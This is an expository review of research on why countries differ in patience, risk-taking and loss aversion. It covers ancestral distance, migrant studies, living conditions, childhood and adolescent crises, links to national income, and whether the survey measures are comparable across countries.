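
### Ancestry

Becker, Enke and Falk (2020), in *Ancient Origins of the Global Variation in Economic Preferences*, use language in this way, along with genes. They start with the migration of early humans out of East Africa, which began around 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. Groups repeatedly broke away from older settlements to found new ones. Populations that separated earlier have had more time to accumulate different experiences and genes, so their preferences should differ more.

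In their model, each population's preference is the sum of the random shocks it has received. Two groups share every shock until they separate, and then each receives its own. The expected gap between them therefore grows with their time apart, even if the shocks push in no particular direction. If the shocks are small and numerous, quadrupling the time apart roughly doubles the expected gap.

Nobody recorded when most populations separated, so Becker and colleagues estimated it from four measures. Two are based on how much the frequencies of particular gene variants differ between populations, because these frequencies drift apart after groups stop having children together. The other two are based on language. One counts how many branches two languages share in the language family tree, and the other counts how many sounds must change to turn 40 basic words of one language into those of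 the other. Becker and colleagues averaged the four measures to get the ancestral distance between two countries.

The 76 GPS countries form 2,850 pairs. For each pair, Becker and colleagues estimated

gap in patience = a + b × ancestral distance + effect of country 1 + effect of country 2 + error

where the gap is the absolute difference between the two national averages. A positive b means that more distantly related countries differ more. The country effects are there because some countries are unusual. Sweden is the most patient country in the GPS, so it differs from nearly everyone, and its country effect absorbs this. What remains is whether Sweden differs more from its distant relatives than from its close ones, compared with what one would expect from Sweden's general oddity.

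The table shows how much the gap widens when ancestral distance rises by one standard deviation, as a percentage of the gaps' standard deviation. Asterisks mark estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level. The controls in the middle column include income, political institutions, climate and geographic distance. In the last column, Becker and colleagues grouped respondents by interview language and used only linguistic distance.

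| Preference | Pairs of countries | Pairs of countries, with controls | Pairs of language groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 14* | 14* | 19* |
| Altruism, returning favours and trust (combined) | 14* | 19* | 9* |
| Willingness to punish unfairness | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Patience | 11 | 1 | 0 |

Ancestry is clearly linked to risk-taking and to generosity and trust, even with controls. Its link to patience is only marginally significant without controls, and it disappears with them or when populations are grouped by language. Becker and colleagues caution that the controls may remove too much. If long-separated populations differ in patience because they settled in different climates, controlling for climate removes part of the effect of separation. But the same controls leave the links to risk-taking and generosity intact, so patience does seem to be less closely linked to ancestry.

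Countries differ at least as much in patience as in the other traits, so a lack of variation does not explain the weak result. Becker and colleagues suggest that differences in patience may have more recent origins. This would fit the farming account, because people took up agriculture long after most of these separations. Two distantly related populations may both have settled where crops rewarded waiting, in which case patience would depend on the quality of the land rather than on how closely populations are related.

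Becker and colleagues also asked whether people who broke away differed from those who stayed, for example because the boldest moved on at each split. If so, preferences would change steadily with distance from East Africa, but the survey shows no such trend. They don't try to separate the effects of genes from those of experience, which they consider hopeless over such a long period, and they say the mechanisms are unclear.

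Even where the link is strong, ancestral distance can predict only how much two countries differ, not which of them is more patient or more willing to take risks. So it can't explain why the 14 patient countries in Western Europe and the English-speaking world stand out.

As evidence that preferences last, Becker and colleagues compare each country's average for people under 40 with its average for people over 40, and report an average correlation of 0.91 across the preferences. If preferences changed quickly from one generation to the next, the correlation would be much lower. But both age groups in a country live with the same prices, banks and laws, which could produce much of the agreement without any inheritance.

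### The migrant test

Comparing migrants within one country avoids this problem. Two people who live in Germany, one with parents from Turkey and one with parents from Italy, face the same inflation, courts and banks. If their patience differs in the same way as average patience in Turkey and Italy, present conditions in Germany can't be the reason.

Galor and Özak applied the test to 2,584 people in the European Social Survey who were born in the country where they were interviewed and had at least one parent from abroad. The survey asked whether they generally plan for the future or take each day as it comes, and Galor and Özak put the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Respondents scored about 2 to 3 points higher where the pre-1500 yield in the parent's home country was one standard deviation higher. For the 568 people with two foreign-born parents, the difference was 5 to 6 points. If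 the trait is inherited, the effect should be larger with two foreign-born parents, as it was here, although the estimate from this small group is imprecise.

The other outcomes were saving and smoking. The results depend on whether the yield comes from before or after 1500:

| Outcome for the children of migrants | Yield before 1500, one standard deviation higher | Gain in yield after 1500, one standard deviation larger |
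|---|---|---|
| Planning for the future (0 to 100) | 2 to 3 points higher | No clear effect |
| Saving for old age | 6 percentage points more likely, but uncertain | 3 percentage points more likely |
| Being a regular smoker (United States) | 4 percentage points less likely | No clear effect |

The column for gains after 1500 matters most for the argument because Galor and Özak treat those gains as a matter of luck. Among migrants' children, these gains have a clear effect only on saving. The link with pre-1500 yield could still reflect something else associated with good farmland, although Galor and Özak control for many geographical features of the parents' country.

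Becker and colleagues ran a different version of the test, using people who had migrated themselves. They grouped GPS respondents by country of birth and compared pairs of groups living in the same country. Across about 4,800 pairs, greater ancestral distance went with larger gaps in all the preferences. The link was strongest for patience, at 9% of a standard deviation, though it had been among the weakest in comparisons between countries. Perhaps differences in income and institutions between countries obscure the link, and it becomes visible when people live in the same country.

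According to the published version by Becker and colleagues, the average pair of groups in this test had only ten respondents in total. The smaller the groups, the more their averages differ by chance. Two groups with the same true patience would typically differ by about 0.8 standard deviations if the survey reached two people from each, but by only 0.25 if it reached twenty. If a country tends to have fewer migrants from distantly related populations, greater ancestral distance could therefore go with larger gaps for purely statistical reasons. The country-of-birth effects in the regression should remove part of this problem, though perhaps not all of it.

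Studying people who migrated themselves also weakens the argument for inheritance. A man who grew up in Argentina and moved to Spain at 30 may be impatient because he remembers Argentine inflation. Galor and Özak avoid this problem by studying migrants' children who were born in the host country and never lived through conditions in the country their parents left.

Both versions show that present conditions in the country of residence can't explain everything. They also largely remove differences in survey method, because interviewers in one country generally use the same questionnaire and the same amounts of money for everyone, but neither version rules out every other explanation.

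People who emigrate are not a random sample of their country. Suppose people in two countries are equally patient on average, but one sends engineers who studied for years to qualify for a visa, while the other sends people fleeing a war. Their children will probably plan for the future differently, and in the test this would look like an effect of national culture. For selection to produce the farming result, migrants from countries with fertile land would have to be more forward-looking, relative to the people who stay behind, than migrants from other countries. Nobody has shown that they are, but richer and poorer countries clearly send different kinds of migrants.

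Family wealth raises a similar difficulty. Parents from a poor country often arrive with little money, and a child who grows up short of money may learn to focus on the present rather than plan ahead. Galor and Özak compare people with similar education and health, and report that also controlling for the person's own income doesn't change the results, although it nearly halves the sample. But a person's adult income is a poor measure of what their parents owned or earned during their childhood. Employers and neighbours may also treat people differently depending on where their parents came from, and the effects of that treatment would also look inherited.

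A difference that parents pass on need not be old. Parents who lost their savings in a currency crisis in the 1980s may teach their children to spend money before it loses its value. The children would learn this through culture, but the lesson would come from a recent change in living conditions. In a 2026 review, Becker and colleagues write that research provides evidence that differences in preferences are culturally transmitted. It is harder to show that the differences began with ancient harvests or migrations, because that claim depends on the measures of crop yield and ancestral distance.

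### Loss aversion

None of these studies measures loss aversion (λ). Chen studied saving and health, and Galor and Özak studied planning, saving and smoking. Becker and colleagues used the GPS risk question, which involves no losses, so the link between ancestry and risk-taking is not evidence that loss aversion has ancient roots.

Galor extended his approach to losses in *Climatic Roots of Loss Aversion* (2018), written with Viacheslav Savitskiy. They argue that when people lived close to subsistence, a bad harvest could end a family line, while a good one helped it much less. Families who took chances did better on average where a drought hit some farms and spared others, but a drought that hit a whole region could wipe out all the risk-takers at once. They report that people whose ancestors came from places with region-wide shocks are more loss averse, and that people whose ancestors came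 from more volatile climates tend to weigh gains and losses more equally.

Unlike the ancestry model, this account predicts which populations should have a high λ. But INTRA and the 30-country experiment rank Africa and Eastern Europe in opposite orders, so predictions based on ancient climates could not match both.

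## The view that living conditions explain the differences

Taking a smaller payment now instead of a larger one later is often sensible. A family that can't pay this month's rent gets little help from a larger sum next year, and people who wait while their currency collapses may end up with money that buys less. So people in two countries could care equally about the future and still answer a survey very differently because their economies differ. If this is the main explanation, average patience should change when prices, incomes or public safety change.

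### Why a patient person might refuse to wait

Wang, Rieger and Hens, who also stress national values, set out a simple model of how this works. In the model people can't borrow freely, so they have to live on whatever money they have at the time. Suppose someone finds an amount A now exactly as good as an amount X later. If both amounts are small compared with what the person has to live on, then

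A/X ≈ δ × u′(future wealth) / u′(present wealth)

Here u′ is the well-being that one extra dollar adds, which is larger for people who have little. A matching question measures A/X. Anyone who reads this ratio as δ assumes that the fraction on the right equals 1, meaning that a dollar will add as much well-being next year as it does today.

Suppose the value of money is its logarithm, as in Galor and Özak's farming model. An extra dollar then adds half as much value for someone with twice as much money. Before discounting by δ, the value of a future dollar relative to a present one is present wealth divided by future wealth. Take two students who both have a δ of 0.95 and $400 a month to live on. The first expects to have the same next year, at the same prices, so she would give up $100 now for 100/0.95, or about $105, in a year. The second will graduate soon and expects $520 a month in today's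 prices, so she would need 100/(0.95 × 400/520), or about $137. If she also expects prices to rise by 20%, she would need 20% more, about $164. Their survey answers would imply discount rates of 5% and 64%, even though they care equally about the future.

Poverty can have the same effect when people need a minimum to survive. Suppose two workers each need $250 a month for food and rent, have a δ of 0.95, and expect a 5% raise. One earns $300 and the other $3,000. Only the money left after the $250 affects their choices, and it will rise from $50 to $65 for the first worker and from $2,750 to $2,900 for the second. The poorer worker would need about $13.70 in a year to give up $10 today, and the richer one about $11.10. If neither expected a raise, both would ask for about $10.50, so in this model poverty looks like impatience only when people expect their income to rise.

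The assumption about borrowing is essential. If the second student could get a loan at 10% a year, she could borrow $100 today, accept a later payment of $137, repay $110 and keep $27. Waiting would be worthwhile for any payment above $110, so her answer would depend on the interest rate and would not reveal her δ.

The model also predicts whether a given living condition should change β or δ. If the second student's income rises once to $520 and then stays there, every later payment is multiplied by 400/520, or 0.77, whether it comes in one year or ten. Leaving out inflation, her answers would give a β of 0.77 and a δ of 0.95, so a temporary shortage of money would look exactly like present bias. Steady inflation of 20% would reduce the value of money by the same proportion every year, which lowers the measured δ to 0.79 and leaves β unchanged. In the INTRA survey, groups of countries differed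 widely in β and hardly at all in δ. So if living conditions caused those differences, temporary shortages or doubts about being paid are more likely causes than steady inflation or growth.

### Income, inequality and inflation

Ruggeri and colleagues surveyed people in 61 countries and related each person's discounting score, where a higher score means less patience, to the state of their country's economy and to their own finances. They adjusted for age, education and employment. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and rises as incomes become more unequal.

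| Condition | Coefficient or pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| National income per person | −0.07 | People in richer countries are more patient |
| Inequality (Gini index) | 0.09 | People in more unequal countries are less patient |
| Own income compared with the country's median | −0.01 | No clear link |
| Own financial assets | Curved | People with more assets are more patient, except the very wealthy |
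| Own debt | Curved | People with more debt are more patient, mainly at low and medium levels |
| Inflation | Curved | Modest link at ordinary rates, strong at very high ones |

The coefficients for national income and inequality are small. If they describe the effect of a one-standard-deviation change, as such coefficients usually do, each effect is roughly a third of a point on the 19-point scale. By comparison, the averages for Japan and Argentina are seven points apart.

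The lack of a link with a person's own relative income is more surprising. A low earner in a rich, equal country is apparently not much less patient than a high earner in the same country. In Columbia Mailman School's *Economic Inequality and Instability Impacts Long-Term Decision-Making Around the World*, Ruggeri says that wealthy people in unstable and unequal economies are also more likely to favour the near term. Personal finances still matter, however, because people with more assets were more patient. The limited-borrowing model would predict this, because savings are a better guide than this month's income to whether a family can afford to wait. The model could also explain the odd result for debt, if people with debts are mostly those banks will lend to.

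Ruggeri and colleagues also use American spending records to argue that people with low incomes don't decide differently from other people. When 15,568 people received government stimulus payments in 2020, those earning under about $28,000 a year spent more than 23 times their earlier level in the first days, compared with about 10 times for people with higher incomes. After that, each income group's spending relative to its earlier level followed almost the same path.

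Inflation has the clearest effect, partly because it reduces what a later payment can buy. Prices in Argentina, the least patient country in the survey, rose by about 50% in 2021. The survey's most generous offer was 50% more money after a year, which at that rate of inflation would buy only as much as the smaller sum buys today. An Argentine who expected such inflation, and who valued next year as much as this year, would have refused the two lower offers and had no preference between the highest offer and the immediate payment. Argentina's score is therefore weak evidence of how much its people care about the future.

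Inflation arithmetic doesn't explain people's choices about payments, however. Someone who expects 50% inflation should be eager to put off a bill, because $550 paid in a year costs only about $367 in today's money. Yet Ruggeri and colleagues found that people in countries with extreme inflation discounted gains very steeply but not payments, so they weren't simply converting future sums into today's prices. Perhaps they doubted that others would pay them, or disliked owing money in an unpredictable economy. Both would still be reactions to living conditions, but the limited-borrowing model includes neither.

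### Expecting a shorter life

People who expect to die young have less reason to wait, and economists have long given this as a reason for discounting. This is hard to test because older people have fewer years left but also differ from younger people in other ways. *Life Expectancy, Age, and Patience* (Sunde, Falk and Hermle, 2026) combines the GPS with United Nations life tables, which give remaining life expectancy by age, sex and country. A 40-year-old in South Africa and a 40-year-old in the United States, for example, have different numbers of years ahead of them.

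The three researchers compared people while holding age, gender and country constant, which removes the effect of anything shared by everyone in a country, including a common culture. Patience was about 16% of a standard deviation higher with ten more years of life expectancy. This figure hardly changed when they controlled for education, household income, religion and language. Life expectancy had no clear link with risk-taking, altruism or trust.

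If the link were causal and held between countries, a 15-year gap in remaining life expectancy would correspond to a difference in patience of about 0.24 standard deviations. That is more than a third of the patience gap between Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa in the GPS. But the three researchers call the link a correlation, and patient people may live longer because they look after their health. The researchers reduce this problem by using average death rates instead of each respondent's own survival prospects. Life tables from as far back as 1970 gave nearly the same result.

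The GPS question involves a wait of only one year, so a rational response to the risk of dying before the money arrives is unlikely to explain the differences by itself. Someone with a 1% chance of dying within the year has a reason to ask for about $1 extra to wait for $100, and most working-age adults face a smaller risk. If shorter lives make people less patient, it is probably by changing how they think about the future in general.

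The same study also found that people who thought better of their country's institutions, such as its courts and government, were more patient. It found no clear link between patience and the average national income, level of democracy or amount of political violence that people had lived through. Life expectancy at birth did not matter either once the researchers took people's remaining years into account, which suggests that patience depends more on how many years people have left than on how long they were expected to live at birth.

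### Georgia before the war

Georgian students, who had by far the highest loss aversion in the INTRA survey, also had exceptionally high discount rates. Wang, Rieger and Hens collected these answers two months before Georgia's war with Russia in August 2008. Tension over the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia had been rising for months, and many students must therefore have known that war was possible.

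Fear of hardship alone would not explain the high discount rates. In the limited-borrowing model, a student with a δ of 0.95 who has $400 a month and expects only $300 next year would accept $79 next year in place of $100 now, because she will need the money more then. The threat of war more plausibly raises discount rates by making people doubt that they will receive the money or be able to use it. A student with the same δ who sees a 40% chance of this happening needs 100/(0.95 × 0.6), or about $175, next year to give up $100 now.

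The timing of the survey is unlikely to fully explain the result, since Georgia was still among the three least patient countries when Gallup ran the GPS in 2012. Georgian culture could be the reason, or the war could have had a lasting effect. The country also went through a civil war and hyperinflation in the early 1990s, and Georgians who were teenagers then were in their thirties by 2012.

### Crises in adolescence

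Early hardship seems to have lasting effects on patience. Bertermann (2026), in *The Adolescent Origins of Patience*, used the GPS to study the effects of natural disasters, inflation crises, and government debt defaults. People who lived through these events between the ages of 13 and 17 were less patient in the long run. Similar events before or after those ages had no detectable effect.

One way to test this view is to compare people of different ages in the same country. Argentina, for example, stopped paying its debts at the end of 2001. Argentines who were 15 then and those who were 22 share a language, a religious tradition and ancestors, and in 2012 they faced the same prices and courts. If the younger group is less patient than expected for its age, neither inherited national values nor present conditions can easily explain the difference.

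This also differs from the limited-borrowing model, in which people's answers depend only on what they have now and expect later. In that model, a crisis that ended 20 years ago should matter only if it changed those things. In Bertermann's results, the crisis changes people's underlying patience. If this is right, ending inflation would make a country more patient only gradually, as new generations grow up without it.

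A crisis may also affect children who never lived through it. Bertermann found similar effects among second-generation immigrants in Germany when the instability occurred in their parents' country of origin and reached them only through their families. For example, a girl born in Germany to Turkish parents might have been 15 when Turkey's currency collapsed in 2001. The collapse would not have affected her school or her parents' wages, but she may have heard relatives describe how their savings lost value. Bertermann concludes that the mechanism is more psychological than material.

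This result makes it harder to separate living conditions from culture, because families seem to have passed on the effects of a recent crisis to children who never lived through it. Under the migrant test, the girl's impatience would count as inherited from Turkey, although it came from a financial crisis in a particular year. But if her impatience went back to ancient harvests, her age at the time of the crisis should make no difference, so at least some of what families pass on seems to be recent.

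Studies that follow children as they grow up also support this view. In rich countries, children usually become more patient with age. Sutter (2026), in *Shocks disrupt patience growth in children and youth*, reports that in Bangladesh, where natural disasters are common, patience instead declines between the ages of 7 and 18, and that exposure to shocks drives the decline. In Germany, a rich country, exposure to a major flood in 2013 also flattened or reversed the usual rise. Children in two very different cultures therefore responded in the same way, as one would expect if circumstances cause the response.

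Whether adults respond too is less clear. *Global Evidence of the Impacts of Natural Disasters on Economic Preferences* (2024), which covers 64 countries, reports that people who had recently experienced a disaster were less patient on average, and that the effects were strongest among those less able to recover. Bertermann found no detectable effect of shocks outside adolescence. Both findings could be right if shocks make adults less patient only while they are short of money but have a lasting effect on teenagers. *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs* (2024), a review by Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo, treats the age at which people experience a shock and the permanence of its effects as central questions for the field.

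### Loss aversion and wealth

There is much less research on living conditions and loss aversion. In theory, poverty should make people look more loss averse. Suppose a student has $50 a month left after paying for essentials and values that money logarithmically. Losing $25 would halve it, so she will risk that loss on a coin flip only if she could win at least $50, which would double it. INTRA's method would give her a λ of 2, although she has no loss aversion in the prospect-theory sense. A student with $2,750 left would need a possible win of about $25.20 to take the same risk, which gives a λ of about 1.

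Poorer countries don't consistently show higher loss aversion. In the 30-country experiment λ was higher in poorer countries, but in INTRA economic factors mattered little, perhaps partly because Wang and colleagues had adjusted the amounts to local conditions. Poverty also can't account for Georgia's λ of 7.5, because a student in this example would reach that figure only if she had about $29 to spare, and then she couldn't afford the $100 coin flip.

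In pension-fund data, Xie and colleagues found that λ was higher in countries with a higher GDP per person, the opposite of what the poverty argument predicts. This held after they allowed for government debt, political stability and the development of financial markets, and when they changed the assumed curvature of the value function. λ was also higher where regulation was more efficient and investment freer. Xie and colleagues suggest that wealthier investors suffer more from disappointing results.

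This result may come from the way they calculated λ, though. Their method gives lower estimates where interest rates on cash are high, and some of the poorer countries in the sample, such as Brazil, South Africa and Turkey, had very high rates. Higher government debt was associated with a lower λ, but this may be partly due to Greece, which had high debt and a very low estimate. INTRA found little connection, and its result is probably safer to rely on for now, although it surveyed only students.

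### Does patience make countries rich?

Patience could also affect living conditions, because patient people save more and stay in school longer, which could make their countries rich. Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues (2022) examined this possibility with the GPS in *Patience and Comparative Development*. They found that average patience alone accounts for about 40% of the variation in national income per person (on a logarithmic scale). More patient countries also have more capital, more schooling and more researchers.

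They then made the same comparison between regions of the same country and between individuals. The table shows how much higher income is where patience is one standard deviation higher. One standard deviation is slightly more than the gap in patience between the English-speaking countries and Latin America.

| Comparison | Income where patience is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| Countries, allowing for geography, climate and trust | 5.6 times as high |
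| Regions within a country | About 19% higher |
| Individuals within a country | About 5% higher |

Noise in individual answers would weaken the link in the last row, but it can't explain a difference this large. Sunde and colleagues calculate that, for noise to explain it, the correlation between the same person's answers to the same question asked twice would have to be only 0.02, far below the usual figure.

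Their own explanation is that patience has a larger effect on a country's income than on a person's. When many people save and study, capital and skills become more plentiful, and everyone's productivity may rise. In their model of such an economy, changes in wages and interest rates alone roughly double the effect of patience. When the model also includes the benefits that educated workers bring to others, it comes close to reproducing the whole pattern. However, they chose some of the model's numbers to match these same estimates. The model therefore shows that patience could produce the differences in income, but its good fit isn't separate evidence that it did.

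A national cause of both patience and wealth, such as reliable courts or stable prices, would also make the link between them strong between countries and weak within them. Sunde and colleagues tested for such causes by controlling for them when comparing countries. When they control only for continent, one more standard deviation of patience goes with 1.84 more log points of income, where one log point means about 2.7 times as much. This falls to 0.77 when they also control for property rights and democracy, and to 1.04 with life expectancy. Controlling for inflation and interest rates does not reduce it. Much of the link between patience and income therefore overlaps with institutions and health, but not all of it. The overlap is hard to interpret, since patient people may build better institutions.

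Two further tests count against the simplest version of the living-conditions view, that money alone makes people patient. Sunde and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the patience of each country's richest fifth, who are least likely to be short of cash, and the link with national income stayed strong. They also looked at oil, which makes some countries rich whatever their people's attitudes. If money alone made people patient, countries that produce more oil per person should be more patient, but the correlation was close to zero (−0.04). These tests do less to rule out instability as a cause. Rich people still have to deal with their country's courts, however unreliable, and oil income often rises and falls sharply or never reaches most families.

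Nearly all of the link between patience and development comes from the staircase question about money, and hardly any from people's ratings of their own willingness to wait. This fits the living-conditions view well, because in the limited-borrowing model, answers about money depend on a person's circumstances, while a general self-assessment need not. The evidence isn't decisive, though, because self-assessments may be less reliable outside the West.

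Sunde and colleagues also find that patient countries have grown faster since the Second World War, but they don't claim to have shown that patience causes wealth. The survey measured patience in 2012, near the end of that period, so growth could equally have made people patient. Bertermann's comparison of age groups is stronger evidence that living conditions affect patience. Patience and living conditions may well affect each other, with patient people building prosperous, stable countries where children learn that waiting is worthwhile.

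How much patience adds to national wealth depends mainly on how much stronger its effects are for a country than for an individual. If patience raised a country's income only at the rate found among individuals, the whole gap in patience between Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa would account for an income difference of only about 3%.

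## Do the surveys measure the same thing in every country?

National values, inherited culture and living conditions are competing explanations for the differences between country averages. Testing them makes sense only if the same average answer means the same thing in Kenya and Germany. If Kenyans understand a question differently, doubt that they would receive the money, or rate themselves by a different standard, part of the gap between the two countries comes from the questionnaire rather than from people's preferences.

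A question can accurately measure differences between people within every country and still mislead about differences between countries. Suppose people in two countries rate their own patience from 0 to 10 by comparing themselves with their neighbours, so that someone of ordinary patience for their country answers 5. The ratings would track patience perfectly within each country, but both countries would average 5 even if nearly everyone in one were more patient than nearly everyone in the other. Most of the tests below check how well a question works within a country, and only a few check whether the averages are comparable.

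### Repeating the German test in five countries

*The Preference Survey Module* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2016) found that two questions together best predicted how German students chose between earlier and later payments of real money. One was a hypothetical price list with 25 rows, and the other asked students to assess themselves in comparison with other people. For the GPS, Falk, Becker and colleagues replaced these with the shorter staircase and a general self-assessment. All the students attended the University of Bonn, so the test couldn't show whether the questions work elsewhere.

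Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, repeated it with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. The students came to a laboratory twice, a week apart. They made paid choices about time in one session and answered survey questions about time in the other. The paid choices were two price lists of 25 rows. Each row offered a fixed amount today or an amount in 12 months, which grew from row to row. The further down the list a student switched to waiting, the less patient she was.

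The table shows how well the two GPS questions predicted these choices. The middle columns give the change in paid patience, in standard deviations, when one answer rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same. Asterisks mark estimates that could easily be zero.

| Country | Staircase | Self-assessment | Variation in paid choices that both explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (original study) | 0.44 | 0.18 | 30% |
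| United States | 0.37 | 0.24 | 28% |
| China | 0.41 | 0.12 | 23% |
| Iran | 0.19 | 0.21 | 12% |
| Colombia | 0.30 | 0.07* | 11% |
| Kenya | 0.19 | 0.06* | 4% |

The staircase predicted paid choices in all six countries, so people's answers about imaginary money are not arbitrary, but it predicted them much less accurately in Iran, Colombia and Kenya. Explaining 30% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55, and 4% to about 0.2. Even a perfect question would have a correlation with paid choices well below 1, because people answer differently from week to week. If the correlation between answers on two occasions were 0.6 for both measures, the highest possible correlation between the staircase and paid choices would also be 0.6. By that standard, the German and American correlations are close to the maximum and the Kenyan one is far below it.

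Kosfeld and colleagues also report that the staircase alone explains 35% of the variation when they pool all six countries. This is more than both questions together explain in any single country, because the pooled regression also includes an indicator for each country. The self-assessment reaches 29% in the same kind of regression, but its correlation with paid choices is only 0.28, which corresponds to about 8%, so the country indicators must account for roughly a fifth of the variation. The 35% therefore does not measure how accurate the staircase is in any one country.

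Kenya's poor fit seems to be specific to the questions about delayed payments. The staircase format is an unlikely cause, because the GPS also uses a staircase to measure willingness to take risks, and that one predicted paid gambles at least as well in Kenya as in Germany (0.32 against 0.22). Translation can't be the cause, because the Kenyan students answered in English, as the Americans did, although English may not have been their first language. Perhaps some students trusted the laboratory to pay them in a year but would not have trusted whoever makes the survey's imaginary offer.

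An earlier study, *Using Survey Questions to Measure Preferences* (Bauer, Chytilová and Miguel, 2020), found a better fit among much poorer Kenyans. It tested 123 residents of Kibera, a low-income neighbourhood of Nairobi, whose average income was about $3 a day. Participants earned about two and a half days' typical income from the experiments. The staircase correlated with their paid choices at 0.40, compared with 0.55 in Germany, but the self-assessments did not correlate with paid choices at all. The staircase can therefore still be informative among people with low income and little schooling. The paid choices involved a wait of three months instead of 12, which may have made participants more confident that the later payment would arrive. With only 123 people, the difference between the two Kenyan results could also be partly chance.

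Kosfeld and colleagues then asked whether the GPS would have had different questions if it had been designed somewhere other than Bonn. They ran the original selection procedure separately on each country's data. A hypothetical choice between money now and money later ranked first in every country, as a price list in most and as a staircase in Iran and Kenya. The second question varied between countries. In China it was about failing to keep good resolutions, and in Kenya about how much the student saved each month. But it added so little accuracy that these differences hardly mattered.

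### Rating oneself

Local standards are most likely to affect self-assessments, which also match paid choices least closely. Kosfeld and colleagues used principal component analysis, which groups answers that tend to vary together. For each of the six traits in the GPS, the paid choices and their hypothetical versions fell into one group, and most of the self-assessments fell into others. The researchers conclude that choices and self-assessments capture different aspects of the same trait, and that neither can easily replace the other.

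Part of this split may come from the format of the questions. A price list and a staircase both ask people to compare two sums of money, and someone who answers one cautiously will probably answer the other the same way, however patient she is. The technique also forces its groups to be uncorrelated, so the split doesn't mean that self-assessments are unrelated to paid choices.

Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, which combines eight data sets with about 13,000 people, mainly from the United States and Britain. After they corrected for random error, self-assessments correlated with paid choices only about two thirds as strongly as in the German study. They also ranked 43 American states by residents' average self-assessment and again by their average paid choices. The two rankings had no statistically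 significant relation for any of the six traits, including impatience.

If self-assessments can't rank states that share a language and a currency, they seem unlikely to rank 76 countries correctly. This is a good reason to distrust them, but it doesn't prove that they fail between countries. The state averages are noisy, since the 43 states had about 115 respondents each on average and some had as few as 25. States also probably differ less than countries do, which makes real differences harder to detect.

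The same study, by Chapman and colleagues, gives two reasons why the surveys might not measure the same thing in every country. Many people answer 0, 5 or 10 on an 11-point scale, and people with lower cognitive ability do so more often, so a country's average depends partly on how its people use scales. The study also found signs that Americans and Britons interpret the questions differently, although both read them in English. Finally, it shows mathematically that two closely correlated measures can have opposite relations with a third variable. For example, if two measures correlate at 0.9, one can still have a correlation of 0.22 with income and the other −0.22.

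The data Rieger and colleagues assembled for their index of time preference may include an example of people answering by local standards. One of their sources, the GLOBE project, asked people in 58 societies how future-oriented their society is and how future-oriented it should be. Countries where people describe their society as future-oriented tend to be patient in the GPS (a correlation of 0.68), while countries where people most want a future-oriented society tend to be impatient (−0.54). Questions about behaviour and questions about values can therefore rank countries in nearly opposite orders, possibly because people value planning most where they see too little of it.

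Differences in local standards probably distort the GPS patience index modestly, because self-assessments make up only 29% of it. If a local standard raised every self-assessment in a country by 0.3 standard deviations, the country's patience score would rise by about 0.1, compared with a gap of 0.65 between Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa.

Kosfeld and colleagues also compared the averages of their six countries with other national data. Average patience in the paid choices roughly followed Hofstede's long-term orientation and the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Average self-assessed patience followed long-term orientation less closely and showed no link with development. Similarly, Sunde and colleagues found that the link between patience and national income comes almost entirely from the staircase. Six countries are too few to settle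 the matter. Choices about money may measure patience better, or they may be more sensitive to how much money people have.

Self-assessments did better at predicting how individuals behave, for example whether they invested in securities. That may be because the students also reported their own behaviour, and people who want to look good can do so in both answers. For patience, the paid choices, the staircase and the self-assessment were about equally good predictors. Scoring one standard deviation higher on any of the three went with a similar increase in a student's likelihood of saving.

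### Imaginary money and doubtful payments

According to Rieger and colleagues, none of the six studies behind their index paid people for their answers about time. They cite several studies in which payment made no significant difference to the answers, though one of these is the German validation study itself. The results from the five new countries also suggest that using hypothetical money is a small problem, since hypothetical choices were consistently the best predictors of paid ones. But Kosfeld and colleagues put the answers on a common scale within each country before comparing them, so their test would not detect it if everyone in one country were more patient with hypothetical money than with real money.

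Doubt about whether the later payment will arrive can have a much larger effect. Suppose a woman would give up €100 today for no less than €120 in a year if she were sure of being paid. She would score 26 out of 32 on the GPS staircase. If she thinks there is a one in four chance that the money never comes, and is neutral about risk, she needs €160 (120/0.75), and her score falls to 15 even though she is just as patient.

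Paying people doesn't solve this problem, because a participant who distrusts the laboratory will take the money today. The laboratories in the five countries therefore guaranteed the later payments, promised to adjust them for inflation, and sent them through familiar digital services. If doubt and inflation fully explained the differences between countries, these precautions should have removed most of them. Yet roughly a fifth of the variation in paid choices was still between the six countries. This is fairly good evidence that something else also differs, provided that students in Tehran and Nairobi believed the guarantee as readily as students in Santa Barbara.

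Another way to estimate the effect of doubt is to check whether trusting people wait more often. In the GPS, people who assume that others have good intentions are barely more patient than other people in the same country (a correlation of 0.04 in data from Falk and colleagues). But someone who trusts their neighbours may still distrust their bank. Sunde, Falk and Hermle found that people who thought better of their country's institutions were more patient, so doubts about institutions may matter more.

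Whether such doubt counts as an error depends on the purpose of the survey. A measure that includes doubt may be better for predicting whether people will open a savings account, because the same doubt will affect that decision. But doubt makes the answers harder to interpret when the survey is meant to test whether a culture teaches people to care about the future.

### Students and everyone else

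INTRA surveyed only students, and so did the repeated validation. Kosfeld and colleagues compared their students' survey answers with those of the representative GPS samples from the same six countries, and found no significant difference in how widely the answers varied, for patience or any other trait. This is reassuring about how much countries differ, but the test compares only the spread, so it can't show whether students are more patient than other people, or whether that gap is the same in each country.

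Average patience by country in INTRA's student samples and the GPS's representative samples correlates at 0.63, even though the students chose between this month and next month and the GPS asked about a one-year delay. Student samples therefore seem good enough to place a country roughly on the patience scale, but not exactly.

### Wording and amounts

Falk and colleagues had each question translated in three steps, with a third translator translating the result back into the original language. They also tested the questions on more than 220 people in 22 countries. They changed "lottery" to "draw" because some Muslim participants objected to it, and "charity" to "good cause" because it confused people in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Tests with 10 to 15 people per country can reveal words that offend or confuse, but not a phrase that slightly shifts the average answer. The staircase is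 less likely to have this problem than the self-assessment because it consists mostly of numbers.

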